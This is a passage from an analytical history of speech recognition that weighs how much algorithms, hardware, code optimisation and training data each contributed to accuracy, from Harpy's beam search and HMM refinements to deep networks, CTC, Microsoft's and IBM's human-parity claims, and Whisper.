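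Viterbi search saves little work when there are only six routes. But two seconds of speech make 200 frames, and if every state led to just two others, there would be about 10⁶⁰ routes from a single starting point. In a network of 15,000 states, the size of Harpy's, the search would compute 15,000 × 200, or 3 million, state scores. Hardware could not have closed that gap, because a computer that doubled in speed every 18 months would need more than 250 years to do so.

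Beam search, the risky kind of pruning mentioned earlier, reduces the work further but gives up the guarantee. Suppose the program drops every state that scores less than a tenth of the best at that frame. It drops state 3 at frame 2, where the best score is 13 times higher, and state 1 at frame 3, where the best is 25 times higher. The winning route survives, and the program doesn't have to extend the routes it dropped. Erman and colleagues report that Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of its nodes. Because the limit applies to scores rather than the number of states, the search widens where the sound is ambiguous and narrows where one candidate is clearly ahead.

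Both methods were in use by 1976, so they are a foundation for the later products rather than part of what changed after 1985. The N-best method, which Schwartz helped to develop, is more recent. A recogniser first uses fast models to list, say, the 100 most probable sentences. A slower model then rescores and reorders only those 100. If it needs a tenth of a second per sentence, this takes ten seconds, whereas no machine could rescore all 10³⁰ possible ten-word sentences.

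Makhoul and Schwartz report that rescoring 100 candidates with models of whole phonemes, instead of separate frames, cut word errors by as much as 20%. But rescoring can't recover a sentence that the first model left off the list. By 1994 researchers had shown that the method worked for vocabularies of up to 5,000 words.

### A hundredfold from search, a hundredfold from workstations

Makhoul and Schwartz come close to separating how much algorithms and hardware each contributed to speed. They report that new search algorithms had made recognition at least 100 times faster, with little or no loss of accuracy, and that workstations had become about 100 times faster in a decade. If the gains simply multiply, recognition became at least 10,000 times faster, and algorithms and hardware contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale. By 1993 a single-processor workstation could perform accurate,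 large-vocabulary recognition in real time using only software, although until shortly before then researchers had expected this to require special chips or several processors.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates rather than measurements from a swap experiment, so they can't show whether search and hardware interacted. The two gains may also cover different periods. The papers that Makhoul and Schwartz cite for the search gain date from 1990 to 1992, which suggests that algorithms gained as much in a few years as hardware did in ten. Schwartz co-wrote two of those papers and may have judged them generously.

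*Speech Recognition Technology*, a critical paper in the same 1994 volume, calls real-time recognition on cheap machines "merely a result of the huge advances in microelectronics", and says those advances owed almost nothing to speech research. This is hard to reconcile with the speed figures. Without the new search algorithms, a system that just ran in real time in 1993 would have been about 100 times slower on the same workstation. But the figures don't answer the paper's main complaint, that speed and small gains in accuracy had not brought machines anywhere near human performance.

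Speed also improved accuracy indirectly, through the overnight experiments described earlier. Suppose one of them took ten hours with the new search on a new workstation. With either the old search or a workstation from a decade earlier, it would have taken 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. With both, it would have taken more than 11 years, and nobody would have tried it. Some of the ideas that reduced errors therefore depended on both kinds of speed-up, even though neither changed the output of a finished recogniser.

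### A fivefold fall in errors

The word error rate in DARPA's programme fell by a factor of five in five years. Makhoul and Schwartz give a figure for each of four changes in acoustic modelling.

| Change | Effect on word errors | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models of a phoneme for different neighbours | Halved | 2 |
| Delta features | Halved | 2 |
| Modelling of effects between words | Down 20% | 1.25 |
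| Better estimation and smoothing of probabilities | Down 20% | 1.25 |

The first change gives the two vowels in "grey whales" separate models. Forty phonemes allow 40³, or 64,000, combinations of a phoneme with a left and a right neighbour. Only a few thousand occur in practice, and developers trained models just for those that appeared in their recordings. For the others, the recogniser used a more general model of the same phoneme.

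Delta features record how much each feature has changed over time. If a feature has the values 3, 5 and 8 in successive frames, the differences are 2 and 3. These differences add no new information, since they are calculated from the original features, but they help because a hidden Markov model treats each frame as independent of the previous one once the state is known. The model therefore can't capture change between frames unless the designer supplies it as a separate number. In this case, researchers halved the errors by working around that limitation, without any additional recordings.

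Smoothing gives a small probability to templates that never occurred in a certain state during training. Simple counting would give them a probability of zero, and a single frame matched to such a template would then make the probability of the whole route zero, however well the other frames fit.

Multiplying the four factors gives

2 × 2 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 6.25

The observed improvement was 5, compared with the product of 6.25. The two numbers need not match, and their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Rounding alone could explain the difference, since changing the two factors of 2 to 1.8 would give a product of 5.1. The changes may also overlap. Delta features and separate models for different neighbours both help with the way one sound runs into the next, so each probably removes some errors that the other would have removed. The papers behind both methods appeared in 1986, and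 some laboratories may already have been using them when the five years began. But the product leaves out better language models and larger training sets, which should have made the total improvement larger than 6.25.

Even with these uncertainties, the figures make it unlikely that hardware directly caused most of the fall. All four changes are algorithmic in the sense used here, because they alter what the recogniser computes. Hardware limited how many of them developers could use, and modelling the effects between words required especially heavy computation.

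### More recordings, shared tests and extra computing time

The effect of training data was less regular. On Resource Management, a collection of sentences about naval resources with a 1,000-word vocabulary, the error rate was inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of training speech:

error rate ∝ 1 / √(hours of training speech)

On the Resource Management test, quadrupling the training recordings halved the errors, which implies that doubling them should cut errors by 29%. But when researchers doubled the training speech for a recogniser of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, errors did not fall significantly. Makhoul and Schwartz suspect that the first result was partly an artefact, because the test sentences in Resource Management followed the same patterns as the training sentences. They also suggest that larger models might have made better use of the extra *Journal*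 recordings. If so, the gain from data would depend on the model and on the computing available to train it, and a rule measured with one model would not carry over to the next.

Shared recordings also served as a common test. Laboratories in the DARPA programme tested their recognisers on the same material every six to nine months, explained their methods to each other and adopted whatever had worked. Makhoul and Schwartz credit this cycle with much of the fall in errors. Padmanabhan and Picheny agree that it sped up progress, but add that almost all successful systems ended up with roughly the same design. An approach that gave poor results for several years before it improved would have been hard to sustain.

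A 1998 test provides a rare measurement of how computing time affected accuracy. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked laboratories to transcribe broadcast news. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports a lowest word error rate of 13.5%, compared with 16.2% the year before. Among systems that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording, the lowest was 16.1%. The limit on computing time therefore raised the lowest error rate by about as much as a year of research had reduced it. The comparison is rough, since the test recordings changed from year to year and different laboratories may have led in each category. Still, it shows that, while the methods were improving, systems of the same generation could make somewhat fewer errors with more computing.

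### The plateau after 2001

The writer Robert Fortner claimed that speech recognition accuracy stalled in 2001, and the Econlib blogger quoted him against Kurzweil. His claim makes the following decade look like a natural experiment, since computers kept getting faster. *Rest in Peas* (Fortner, 2010) puts the plateau at about 80% accuracy. He says that adding data or computing power made no difference, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon found the situation unchanged in 2006. If computing power doubled every 18 months, it grew 64-fold between 2001 and 2010. Text was plentiful too, and Google published a collection of a trillion words in 2006.

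Fortner's explanation of the earlier progress is less convincing. He writes that the core machinery dated from the 1950s and 1960s and had not changed, so progress came mainly from faster computers and more digital text. This fits the mathematics of the hidden Markov model, but it leaves out the changes that each halved the error rate in the 1980s. He would also have to explain why faster computers and more text stopped reducing errors in 2001 if they had caused most of the earlier progress. One possible answer is that the method had a limit to its accuracy, and more computing and data reduced errors very little once it neared that limit.

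Fortner also took the end of testing as a sign that researchers had given up, and gave 2002 as the last year in which NIST tested recognisers on conversation. But NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on telephone conversations in 2002, 2003 and 2004, and on meetings in 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009. This corrects his dates but doesn't refute the plateau, because continued testing doesn't prove that accuracy improved. The change of task does make any plateau harder to establish. Several people talking around a table are harder to transcribe than two people on the telephone, so a better recogniser could score worse on meetings than an older one had on telephone calls.

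Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, replied for the industry in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* that an accuracy figure is meaningless without a well-defined context. Companies that tuned their recognisers on data from real use got more than 90% right on average, and still more in narrow tasks. Fortner's figures illustrate the problem. He puts recognition at "90% wrong" in 1993, a few years after laboratory systems had reached 96% right on a 1,000-word task, so he must have been describing much harder speech. But Pieraccini had a commercial interest in the technology and gave no evidence that accuracy on unrestricted conversation had risen.

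The most important point for dividing the credit is his concession that DARPA cut some of its funding in 2001, mainly for systems that hold a dialogue with the user. After the attacks of 11 September, he says, the agency moved to a large project for interpreting speech and text in many languages. In this natural experiment, therefore, hardware improved while research on recognizing conversational English may have shrunk, and less research would also produce a plateau.

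About 64 times as much computing was not enough by itself to bring the existing methods to human accuracy, and observers still thought the field had stalled. The extra computing did make recognition cheaper. In 1976 Reddy predicted a connected-speech system for $20,000 within ten years. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, which he co-wrote, says that it took longer, but that costs then fell much further than he had expected, until phones offered speech recognition free.

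### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) draws on this history to argue that in AI more generally, "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers build their own knowledge into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from search and learning, which can use much more computation. He attributes this pattern to the steady fall in the price of computation.

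Speech recognition is one of his main examples. In his account, the DARPA competition of the 1970s pitted methods built on human knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract against newer statistical methods, which used hidden Markov models and did much more computation. The statistical methods won, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation.

Sutton claims that some algorithms gain far more from better hardware than others do, which is different from claiming that hardware produced the progress. A swap experiment would show this as a large interaction between algorithm and hardware, with the knowledge-based method ahead on the old machine and the general method ahead on the new one. Dragon partly fits this pattern, since it used several times as much computing as Hearsay-I and made fewer errors.

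The 1976 results fit it badly. Harpy won with hand-written pronunciations and word-boundary rules. It did not use Dragon's transition probabilities, and it needed less computing than any of its rivals in the final comparison. HWIM used 18 times as much computing as Harpy and did far worse, although on a harder task. Reddy drew nearly the opposite lesson at the time, calling the project one of the few cases in AI where adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate. Hidden Markov models did defeat the alternatives a decade later, in DARPA's second programme.

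Sutton's defenders could reply that Harpy belonged on the statistical side. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* groups it with Dragon and Sphinx, which also find the best overall match in one large network, and contrasts all three with Hearsay's cooperating modules. Harpy also won partly by searching more broadly than Hearsay-II, and search is one of Sutton's two favoured methods. But Harpy could search broadly because Lowerre had reduced the computation required, and people still wrote the knowledge in its network.

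In Makhoul and Schwartz's figures, the two largest reductions in error came from modelling the influence of neighbouring sounds and from adding delta features. In both cases, researchers used their knowledge of speech to decide what the model should represent, then set its probabilities by training it on recordings. Sutton treats knowledge and computation as rivals in practice, because researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, but around 1990 the best results came from combining them. The longer period supports him better, since by 2014 researchers using neural networks were going back to plainer measurements of the sound and using training to find the features that engineers had once designed.

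## Neural networks in speech recognition: new method or new hardware

In 2011 researchers at Microsoft replaced one part of the standard recogniser, the Gaussian mixture, with a deep neural network, and errors on telephone conversations fell by about a third. In the presentation *Automatic Speech Recognition*, Schlüter (2017), a speech researcher at RWTH Aachen University, says that other teams soon confirmed reductions of 20% to 30%, and that neural networks had never really been competitive until then. Yet researchers had been putting them into hidden Markov models since about 1990, so the basic idea was 20 years old when it began to outperform the standard method. By then, researchers also had graphics processors and far more recorded speech.

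### Replacing the bell curves

The small HMM in the first section looked up the probability of each sound template in a table. Later recognisers dropped the templates and gave each state a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. If one feature of a sound is usually near 2 for some speakers and near 5 for others, two bell curves centred on 2 and 5 describe it better than one wide curve between them. A real mixture does the same for all features at once.

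*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) presents the shared views of groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. One of the older recognisers it describes has 9,304 states with 40 bell curves each. Every curve has a centre and a width for each of 39 features, plus a weight, so the model has about 29.4 million adjustable numbers (9,304 × 40 × 79).

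The network that replaced these mixtures takes 11 neighbouring frames, or 429 numbers, as input. It has seven hidden layers, each with 2,048 units. Each unit multiplies every number from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum z into a value between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The last layer has one output for each of the 9,304 states, and a softmax turns these outputs into probabilities. The network has about 45 million weights.

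These outputs are the probabilities of each state given the sound, but the HMM needs the probability of the sound given the state. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

p(sound | state) = P(state | sound) × p(sound) / P(state)

Since p(sound) is the same for every state, the recogniser can ignore it and divide each network output by how often that state occurs in the training speech. Suppose the network gives one state a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, but the first accounts for 6% of the training frames and the second for 1%. Their scores are 10 and 30, so the second state fits the sound better. The lexicon, the language model and the search don't need to change.

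Hinton and colleagues explain the advantage with a geometric example. A suitable model needs very few numbers to describe points close to the surface of a sphere, but a mixture needs many bell curves to cover the surface. They argue that speech is similar, because a few moving parts of the mouth and throat produce all the variation in the sound. A mixture also makes poor use of neighbouring frames, whose features are strongly correlated, while a network can use them easily.

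Training changed more than recognition did. Developers first trained an ordinary recogniser with Gaussian mixtures and used it to label every frame of the training speech with a state, a step called forced alignment. They then pre-trained the network, so that each layer learned to model the patterns in the layer below without using the labels. Finally, back-propagation compared the network's outputs with the labels and worked backwards through the layers, adjusting each weight to reduce the error. The new method still depended on the old one for its labels, and the network improved when those labels were better.

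### The same recordings, two acoustic models

Hinton and colleagues compared neural networks with Gaussian mixture models on five tasks. The table includes two tests on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. The figures are word error rates, except those for Bing voice search, which are percentages of sentences with an error.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Network | Mixture, same speech | Mixture, more speech |
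|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test | 309 | 18.5 | 27.4 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard, second test | 309 | 16.1 | 23.6 | 17.1 (2,000 hours) |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 17.5 | 18.8 | |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 30.4 | 36.2 | |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3 | | 16.0 (far more than 5,870 hours) |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6 | 52.3 | |

On the first Switchboard test, the network reduced the error rate from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same 309 hours of speech. The relative reduction is

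(27.4 − 18.5) / 27.4 ≈ 32%

The mixture needed about 2,000 hours of training speech to reach 18.6%, almost the same result. The data-equivalent gain is therefore about 6.5 (2,000 / 309), meaning that the old method needs about 6.5 times as much training speech to match the new one.

This figure is probably too low. The mixture trained on 2,000 hours also adapted to each speaker, processed the speech in several passes and combined the results, while the network did none of this. Without these steps, the mixture would have needed even more speech to match the network. Even with them, it was a percentage point behind the network on the second test.

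The 32% reduction, however, overstates the network's advantage. Neither the network nor the mixture trained on 309 hours adapted to the speaker, and adaptation helps mixtures more than it helps deep networks. On broadcast news and YouTube, where the mixtures did adapt, the networks reduced errors by only 7% and 9%. With adaptation, the mixture could therefore have achieved some of the network's gain on Switchboard.

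In the Switchboard comparison, the two models trained on 309 hours of speech used the same training recordings, test and language model. The language model was trained on transcripts of the 2,000-hour collection, so the network's results drew on text from the extra recordings, though not on their audio. The comparison also didn't match the models on the number of adjustable values (45 million against 29 million) or the computing used for training.

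Limited computing power seriously constrained the training of neural networks. Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues report in *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that one pass through almost 6,000 hours of Google's speech data took about 321 hours, or 13 days, on a graphics processor. According to Hinton and colleagues, such a processor made training 10 to 100 times faster. Without one, a single pass would therefore have taken between four months and nearly four years, and training needs several passes. Gaussian mixtures were much easier to train because developers could divide the work among a cluster of ordinary computers.

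In a smaller comparison, Schlüter varies both the model and the amount of speech. The speech is English broadcast news and conversations, and the training criterion is the same throughout.

| | 50 hours | 250 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 30.2% | 26.4% |
| Deep network | 23.3% | 19.2% |

The network made fewer errors with 50 hours of speech than the mixture did with 250, so its data-equivalent gain is more than fivefold, close to the Switchboard result. The extra 200 hours reduced the mixture's errors by 13% and the network's by 18%, which suggests that the network benefits somewhat more from additional data.

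### Why the hybrids of 1990 did not win

Around 1990, Hervé Bourlard, Nelson Morgan and others were already using neural networks to estimate the probabilities of HMM states. Steve Renals and colleagues published another such hybrid in 1992. Makhoul and Schwartz reported in 1994 that combining neural networks with an HMM had reduced word errors by 10% to 20%. They blamed limited computing power for the small gains from both neural networks and another group of models, which scored whole phonemes at once.

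If computing had been the only obstacle, networks should have overtaken mixtures earlier. Makhoul and Schwartz wrote that they could already see uses for workstations 100 times faster, with 100 times the memory. At the pace of Moore's law, that increase would have come by about 2004, and networks were still behind then. They may have needed much more than a hundredfold increase, but mixtures had also improved, and faster computers had helped mixtures more than networks. Jaitly and colleagues explain that mixtures overtook the early hybrids because their training took less computation and was easy to run in parallel, so developers could train large models on a lot of speech. Mixtures also gained methods for adapting to the speaker and for training the model to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

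Hinton and colleagues report an experiment that comes close to running the 1990 idea on 2011 hardware. The experiment uses 309 hours of speech and the second Switchboard test, and changes the network step by step.

| Acoustic model | Adjustable numbers (millions) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 29.4 | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer, one frame of input | 43.6 | 26.0% |
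| The same, with five extra frames on each side | 45.1 | 22.4% |
| Seven hidden layers, pre-trained | 45.1 | 17.1% |
| Better frame labels | 45.1 | 16.4% |
| Small weights removed | 15.2 | 16.1% |

A large modern network with one hidden layer, which was typical of the early hybrids, made only 5% fewer errors than the mixture. A network with seven hidden layers made 24% fewer errors than the one-layer network. Both networks have 45.1 million weights, so they do about the same amount of arithmetic for each frame. The gain from depth in this comparison therefore came from the algorithm, although any network of this size needed fast hardware to train on 309 hours of speech.

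Schlüter's results with 50 hours of speech support the same conclusion. A network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 31.3%, slightly worse than the best mixture's 30.2%. The rate fell to 25.4% with six layers and 25.3% with nine. The six-layer network had about 30 million weights, compared with 31 million adjustable numbers in the mixture, so its advantage didn't come from size.

Later networks also had more outputs: according to Schlüter, 5,000 or more, compared with about 50 between 1989 and 1994. Fifty is roughly one per phoneme. With thousands, a network can distinguish the same phoneme next to different neighbours, as the better HMM recognisers had done since the 1980s. Even the one-layer network in the table had this improvement, so it was a better design than most of the early hybrids. The true 1990 method might have done worse than that network on 2011 hardware.

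### What became of pre-training

Pre-training was the most obviously new part of the method, and it started the revival. Back-propagation has trouble with deep networks because the error signal can shrink at every layer. For example, if each layer passes back only a quarter of the signal, about one part in 16,000 is left after seven layers, and the lowest layers hardly learn. Pre-training fitted the layers one at a time, which gave back-propagation a better starting point.

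The measured effect of pre-training was small. On TIMIT, a small collection of speech used for testing new methods, pre-training a six-layer network lowered the phoneme error rate from 23.4% to 22.4%. On Switchboard, it reduced the word error rate by less than one percentage point, and by even less for networks with five or more hidden layers. In the Bing task, adding 24 hours of unlabelled speech for pre-training raised the share of correct sentences from 69.6% to 69.8%, while adding the same amount of labelled speech for the final stage of training raised it to 71.7%.

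A year after the four groups' article, researchers no longer thought pre-training was essential. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury write in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* that pre-training is unnecessary when there is a very large amount of labelled speech. In that case, it mainly sets the initial weights to roughly the right scale, which simpler methods can also do. A developer can start from random weights, as long as they are not so large that the error signal explodes or so small that it vanishes.

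An ablation study in 2013 would therefore have shown that pre-training contributed almost nothing on a large task. Pre-training still deserves some historical credit, because it persuaded researchers that deep networks were worth training. The first successful networks were so slow to train, even on graphics processors, that their developers couldn't run enough experiments to find out which parts of the method mattered. Deng and colleagues admit that many of the choices were "intuitive guesses". They credit the later success to better learning procedures, more computing power, more training data and better software engineering, but don't estimate how much each contributed.

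The simple replacement for pre-training needed no new hardware, so someone could in principle have used it in 1990. But without machines fast enough to train a deep network many times, few people would have discovered that it worked on speech. Graphics processors contributed to the gain both by making the final training run practical and by letting researchers find a good method through trial and error.

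Hardware was less of an obstacle once training was finished. A network uses nearly all its weights for every frame, whereas a mixture can skip most of its bell curves. This made networks slow at first, with a real-time factor of 1.6. Hinton and colleagues report that engineers reduced the factor to 0.21 on an ordinary processor, without losing accuracy, by storing each weight in eight bits and using vector instructions. This code optimisation made the network fast enough for live dictation. A graphics processor cut the factor further, to 0.066.

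### Training without frame labels

The deep networks of 2011 still needed a label for every frame, so developers had to build a recogniser with Gaussian mixtures to supply the labels before they could train the network that would replace it. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which Alex Graves and colleagues published in 2006, removes this requirement by training a network from only the recording and its transcript.

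At each frame, a CTC network gives a probability to every letter and to an extra symbol, the blank, which stands for no letter. To turn a sequence of symbols into text, the program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks. Many sequences give the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. Suppose the transcript is the single letter "a", the recording has two frames, and the only symbols are "a" and the blank. In the first frame, the network gives "a" a probability of 0.6 and the blank 0.4. In the second, it gives each 0.5.

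| First frame | Second frame | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a | 0.30 |
| a | blank | a | 0.30 |
| blank | a | a | 0.20 |
| blank | blank | (none) | 0.20 |

The first three rows give the right text, so its total probability is 0.80. Training adjusts the weights to raise this total, and nobody has to decide which frame contains the "a". The blank also lets the program keep double letters, because two l's with a blank between them don't merge. A realistic recording has far too many possible sequences to list, but the program can add up their probabilities frame by frame, much as Viterbi search finds the best path without listing every path.

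Baidu, the Chinese internet company, used CTC to train its Deep Speech 2 recogniser. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks replaced entire pipelines of hand-engineered components, and that the same approach worked for both English and Mandarin. It also reports that the system was, in several cases, competitive with human transcribers on standard tests.

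Amodei and colleagues also say that techniques from high-performance computing made the system seven times faster than its predecessor, cutting experiments from weeks to days, and that this helped them find better algorithms. Part of the algorithmic gain came from faster code, as it had with the overnight experiments of the early 1990s.

An experiment at IBM shows how a new method can be wrongly credited with an improvement. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), Saon, Kurata and colleagues gave their ordinary network the output of a network trained with CTC as extra input, and the error rate fell. They then noticed that the CTC network used different measurements of the sound. When they gave these measurements directly to the ordinary network, without CTC, its error rate fell by the same amount, from 7.7% to 7.2% on Switchboard, so the whole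 gain had come from the measurements.

### The claims of human parity

In October 2016 Microsoft claimed that its recogniser transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reports tests on recordings that NIST had used in 2000, half from Switchboard and half from CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives. IBM's team then measured human performance again and disagreed with Microsoft's claim.

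| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's recogniser | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's human transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's recogniser | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best human transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Microsoft's margin on Switchboard is tiny. The test has about 21,400 words, so 0.1 percentage points is about 21 words. The larger dispute was over how to measure human accuracy. A commercial firm transcribed recordings for Microsoft every week, and Xiong and colleagues added the test to one week's work without comment. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. The resulting error rate is a reasonable estimate of ordinary professional work, but not of the best people can do. Xiong and colleagues cite error rates of 4.1% to 4.5% for extremely careful transcription of a different test.

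IBM hired three transcribers, who listened to the recordings three or four times, and a fourth person checked their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 6.8% on CallHome, compared with 11.3% for Microsoft's transcribers. Saon and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to omitted words. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times, and IBM's best transcriber left it out 20 times. Xiong and colleagues suggest that professionals may leave out words they are unsure of, or may be under pressure to work quickly.

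Comparing a machine with the best of three people sets a high standard. On Switchboard, IBM's recogniser had an error rate of 5.5%, narrowly beating the weakest of the three, who had 5.6% after checking. So whether machines had reached parity on Switchboard depended on which person they were compared with. On CallHome, even the weakest transcriber had an error rate of 8.7% before any checking, well below the machine's 10.3%.

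Saon and colleagues also explain why Switchboard was the easier test for machines. Of its 40 test speakers, 36 appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations, and acoustic models are very good at memorising patterns of speech. The human transcribers had no comparable chance to get used to those voices. Nearly all the training conversations were also between strangers, as in the Switchboard test, while people on CallHome talk more casually.

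Another worry was that researchers had tuned their systems to Switchboard for years. To check, IBM ran its models on four other tests that had not been used for more than a decade. Its improvements to one acoustic model lowered the error rate by 10% on Switchboard and by 8% to 12% on the older tests. The progress was therefore real, but Switchboard overstated the level of accuracy. The improved model had an error rate of 7.2% on Switchboard and between 9.6% and 10.7% on the other tests. The argument continued afterwards. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) cites one paper whose title claims "super-human performance" and another that revisits parity.

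### From 23.6% to 5.8%

Errors fell by a large amount, whatever one thinks of the comparison with people. Hinton and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues report results on the same Switchboard test, so the main steps can go in one table.

| System | Word error rate | Improvement factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture, 309 hours of speech | 23.6% | |
| Deep network of 2011, 309 hours | 16.1% | 1.47 |
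| Microsoft's convolutional network, 300 hours | 10.0% | 1.61 |
| Neural language models added | 7.7% | 1.30 |
| Training speech increased to 2,000 hours | 6.6% | 1.17 |
| Several recognisers combined | 5.8% | 1.14 |

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at many positions in time and frequency, so it can recognise a pattern wherever it occurs. The neural language models use all the earlier words in a sentence to predict the next one, not just the last few. Microsoft's system also adapted to the speaker and used a newer training criterion and a larger conventional language model, so the factor of 1.61 isn't due to the convolutional design alone.

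Together the steps reduced errors by a factor of about 4.1. On a logarithmic scale, extra training speech accounts for 11% of this reduction, but it came late in the sequence. Adding the speech first, using the mixture, lowers the error rate from 23.6% to 17.1%, which is 23% of the total reduction on the same scale. The 23% overstates the effect of the speech because it includes the benefit of speaker adaptation and several passes. In either order, most of the reduction came from changes to the models.

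Xiong and colleagues attribute their progress to "careful engineering and optimization" of networks whose basic structures were already long known. In the terms used here, much of that work was algorithmic, but some was code optimisation. Graphics processors that train one network together have to exchange the weight changes each has calculated, which can take so long that it cancels the benefit of sharing the work. Microsoft's software sent each change as a single bit instead of 32, and carried the rounding error over to the next exchange. Together with some further tuning, this cut the training time from months to between one and three weeks, with little loss of accuracy.

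Hardware has no row in the table, because a faster processor doesn't change the output of a finished model. Its contribution shows in how much computing each model needed. For the same amount of speech, Microsoft's convolutional network took 50 times as much processing to train as a plain deep network. Using a graphics processor instead of an ordinary 12-core processor made the plain network's calculations about 8 times faster and the convolutional network's 78 times faster.

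At the speeds Xiong and colleagues report, training the convolutional network for one pass over 2,000 hours of speech would take 50 days on a single graphics processor. On the ordinary processor, computing the network's outputs for that much speech would take 2.7 years, even without adjusting the weights. The convolutional network was a better algorithm, but Microsoft could not have trained it on that much speech in a practical length of time without graphics processors.

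## Training data and model size as causes of their own

Microsoft's 2016 recogniser learned from about 2,000 hours of telephone calls. Six years later, OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of recordings and transcripts from the internet, about 340 times as much. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* that they used a standard transformer to avoid confusing the effect of the data with that of a better model.

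Training recordings are a separate cause of progress from algorithms and software engineering. A larger collection of speech isn't a better algorithm, because a collection isn't a procedure. Adding speech isn't code optimisation either, because it changes the output. A developer can also change the recordings and keep everything else the same. Jarašiūnas (2026), in *Lithuanian Dialect Speech Recognition Study*, did this for Digisensus, a company that analyses customer calls. A recogniser adapted to 420 hours of Lithuanian telephone speech had an error rate of 41.6% on regional dialects. Adding 82 hours of other spontaneous speech lowered the rate only to 40.0%, but adding 82 hours of dialect speech lowered it to 31.3%. The training settings stayed the same, so the difference between 40.0% and 31.3% comes from how the recorded speakers sounded.

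Model size is harder to classify. A model's design is part of the algorithm as defined here, but the same design can be made wider and deeper without any new idea. Doing so takes more memory and arithmetic, and usually more data to make use of the extra capacity, so gains from size are closer to gains from hardware.

### Making unlabelled and noisy speech usable

The effects of data and algorithms are hard to separate when a new method makes useless recordings useful. In 2020 Baevski and colleagues at Facebook published wav2vec 2.0, which learns mostly from speech without transcripts. During pre-training, the program hides stretches of the sound, and the network uses the sound on either side to pick the missing piece from a set of candidates. The developers then train the network further on a small amount of transcribed speech.

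wav2vec 2.0 was tested on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings with about 960 hours for training and separate test sets of clean and noisier speech. After pre-training on 53,000 hours of speech without transcripts, it needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach error rates of 4.8% on the clean set and 8.2% on the noisier one. A language model trained on text supplied much of the missing knowledge of words. The 53,000 hours would have been of little use without the new method, which in turn needed them to learn from. Data and algorithm therefore interacted, as deep networks and graphics processors did.

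Many of the transcripts collected to train Whisper were bad. Some came from other speech recognisers, and a model trained on those would learn to imitate their output. Radford and colleagues wrote filters to detect signs of machine transcription, such as text entirely in capitals or without a single comma. They also removed near-duplicates and recordings whose language didn't match the transcript. After training a first model, they manually inspected large sources on which it made many errors, and found transcripts that covered only part of the recording or were misaligned with it. The filters are software, but the gain counts as data under the earlier rule for cleaned transcripts.

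OpenAI never published Whisper's training data. *OLMoASR* (2025) describes an attempt to fill this gap by training the same architecture on open data of similar scale and varying how the data are chosen. Earlier imitations of Whisper had used a mix of academic datasets, and *OLMoASR* concludes from their results that the composition of the data is central to accuracy on unfamiliar speech, even when developers also improve the architecture or the training.

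### The same 960 hours, different networks

LibriSpeech has a fixed training set, so it allows a fairly clean comparison of architectures. A recurrent network reads the frames in order and carries a summary forward, whereas a transformer uses attention to relate distant frames. The Conformer, which Gulati and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, adds convolution to the transformer to pick up local patterns. The table gives results from three Google teams: Park and colleagues (2019) for the recurrent network, Zhang and colleagues (2020) for the transformer, and Gulati and colleagues for the Conformer. All the models were trained on the 960 hours, and all the results are without a separate language model.

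| Architecture | Clean speech | Noisier speech |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with attention, 2019 | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Transformer, 2020 | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| Conformer, 2020 | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Errors fell by 25% on clean speech and 37% on noisier speech without any new recordings. The networks also differed in size, tuning and how they produced text, so the architecture may not account for the whole reduction.

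In a more famous LibriSpeech comparison, the training data differs as well as the methods. Radford and colleagues point out that Baidu's Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.3% on the clean test in 2015, and that by 2021 the best rate was 1.4%. But Baidu had trained on about 12,000 hours of transcribed speech, and the paper that Radford and colleagues cite for the 1.4% is also their source for pre-training on a million hours without transcripts. The Conformer's 2.1% is better evidence that improved methods reduced errors, because the Conformer beat Deep Speech 2 with less than a tenth of the transcribed speech.

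### Equal on audiobooks, far apart elsewhere

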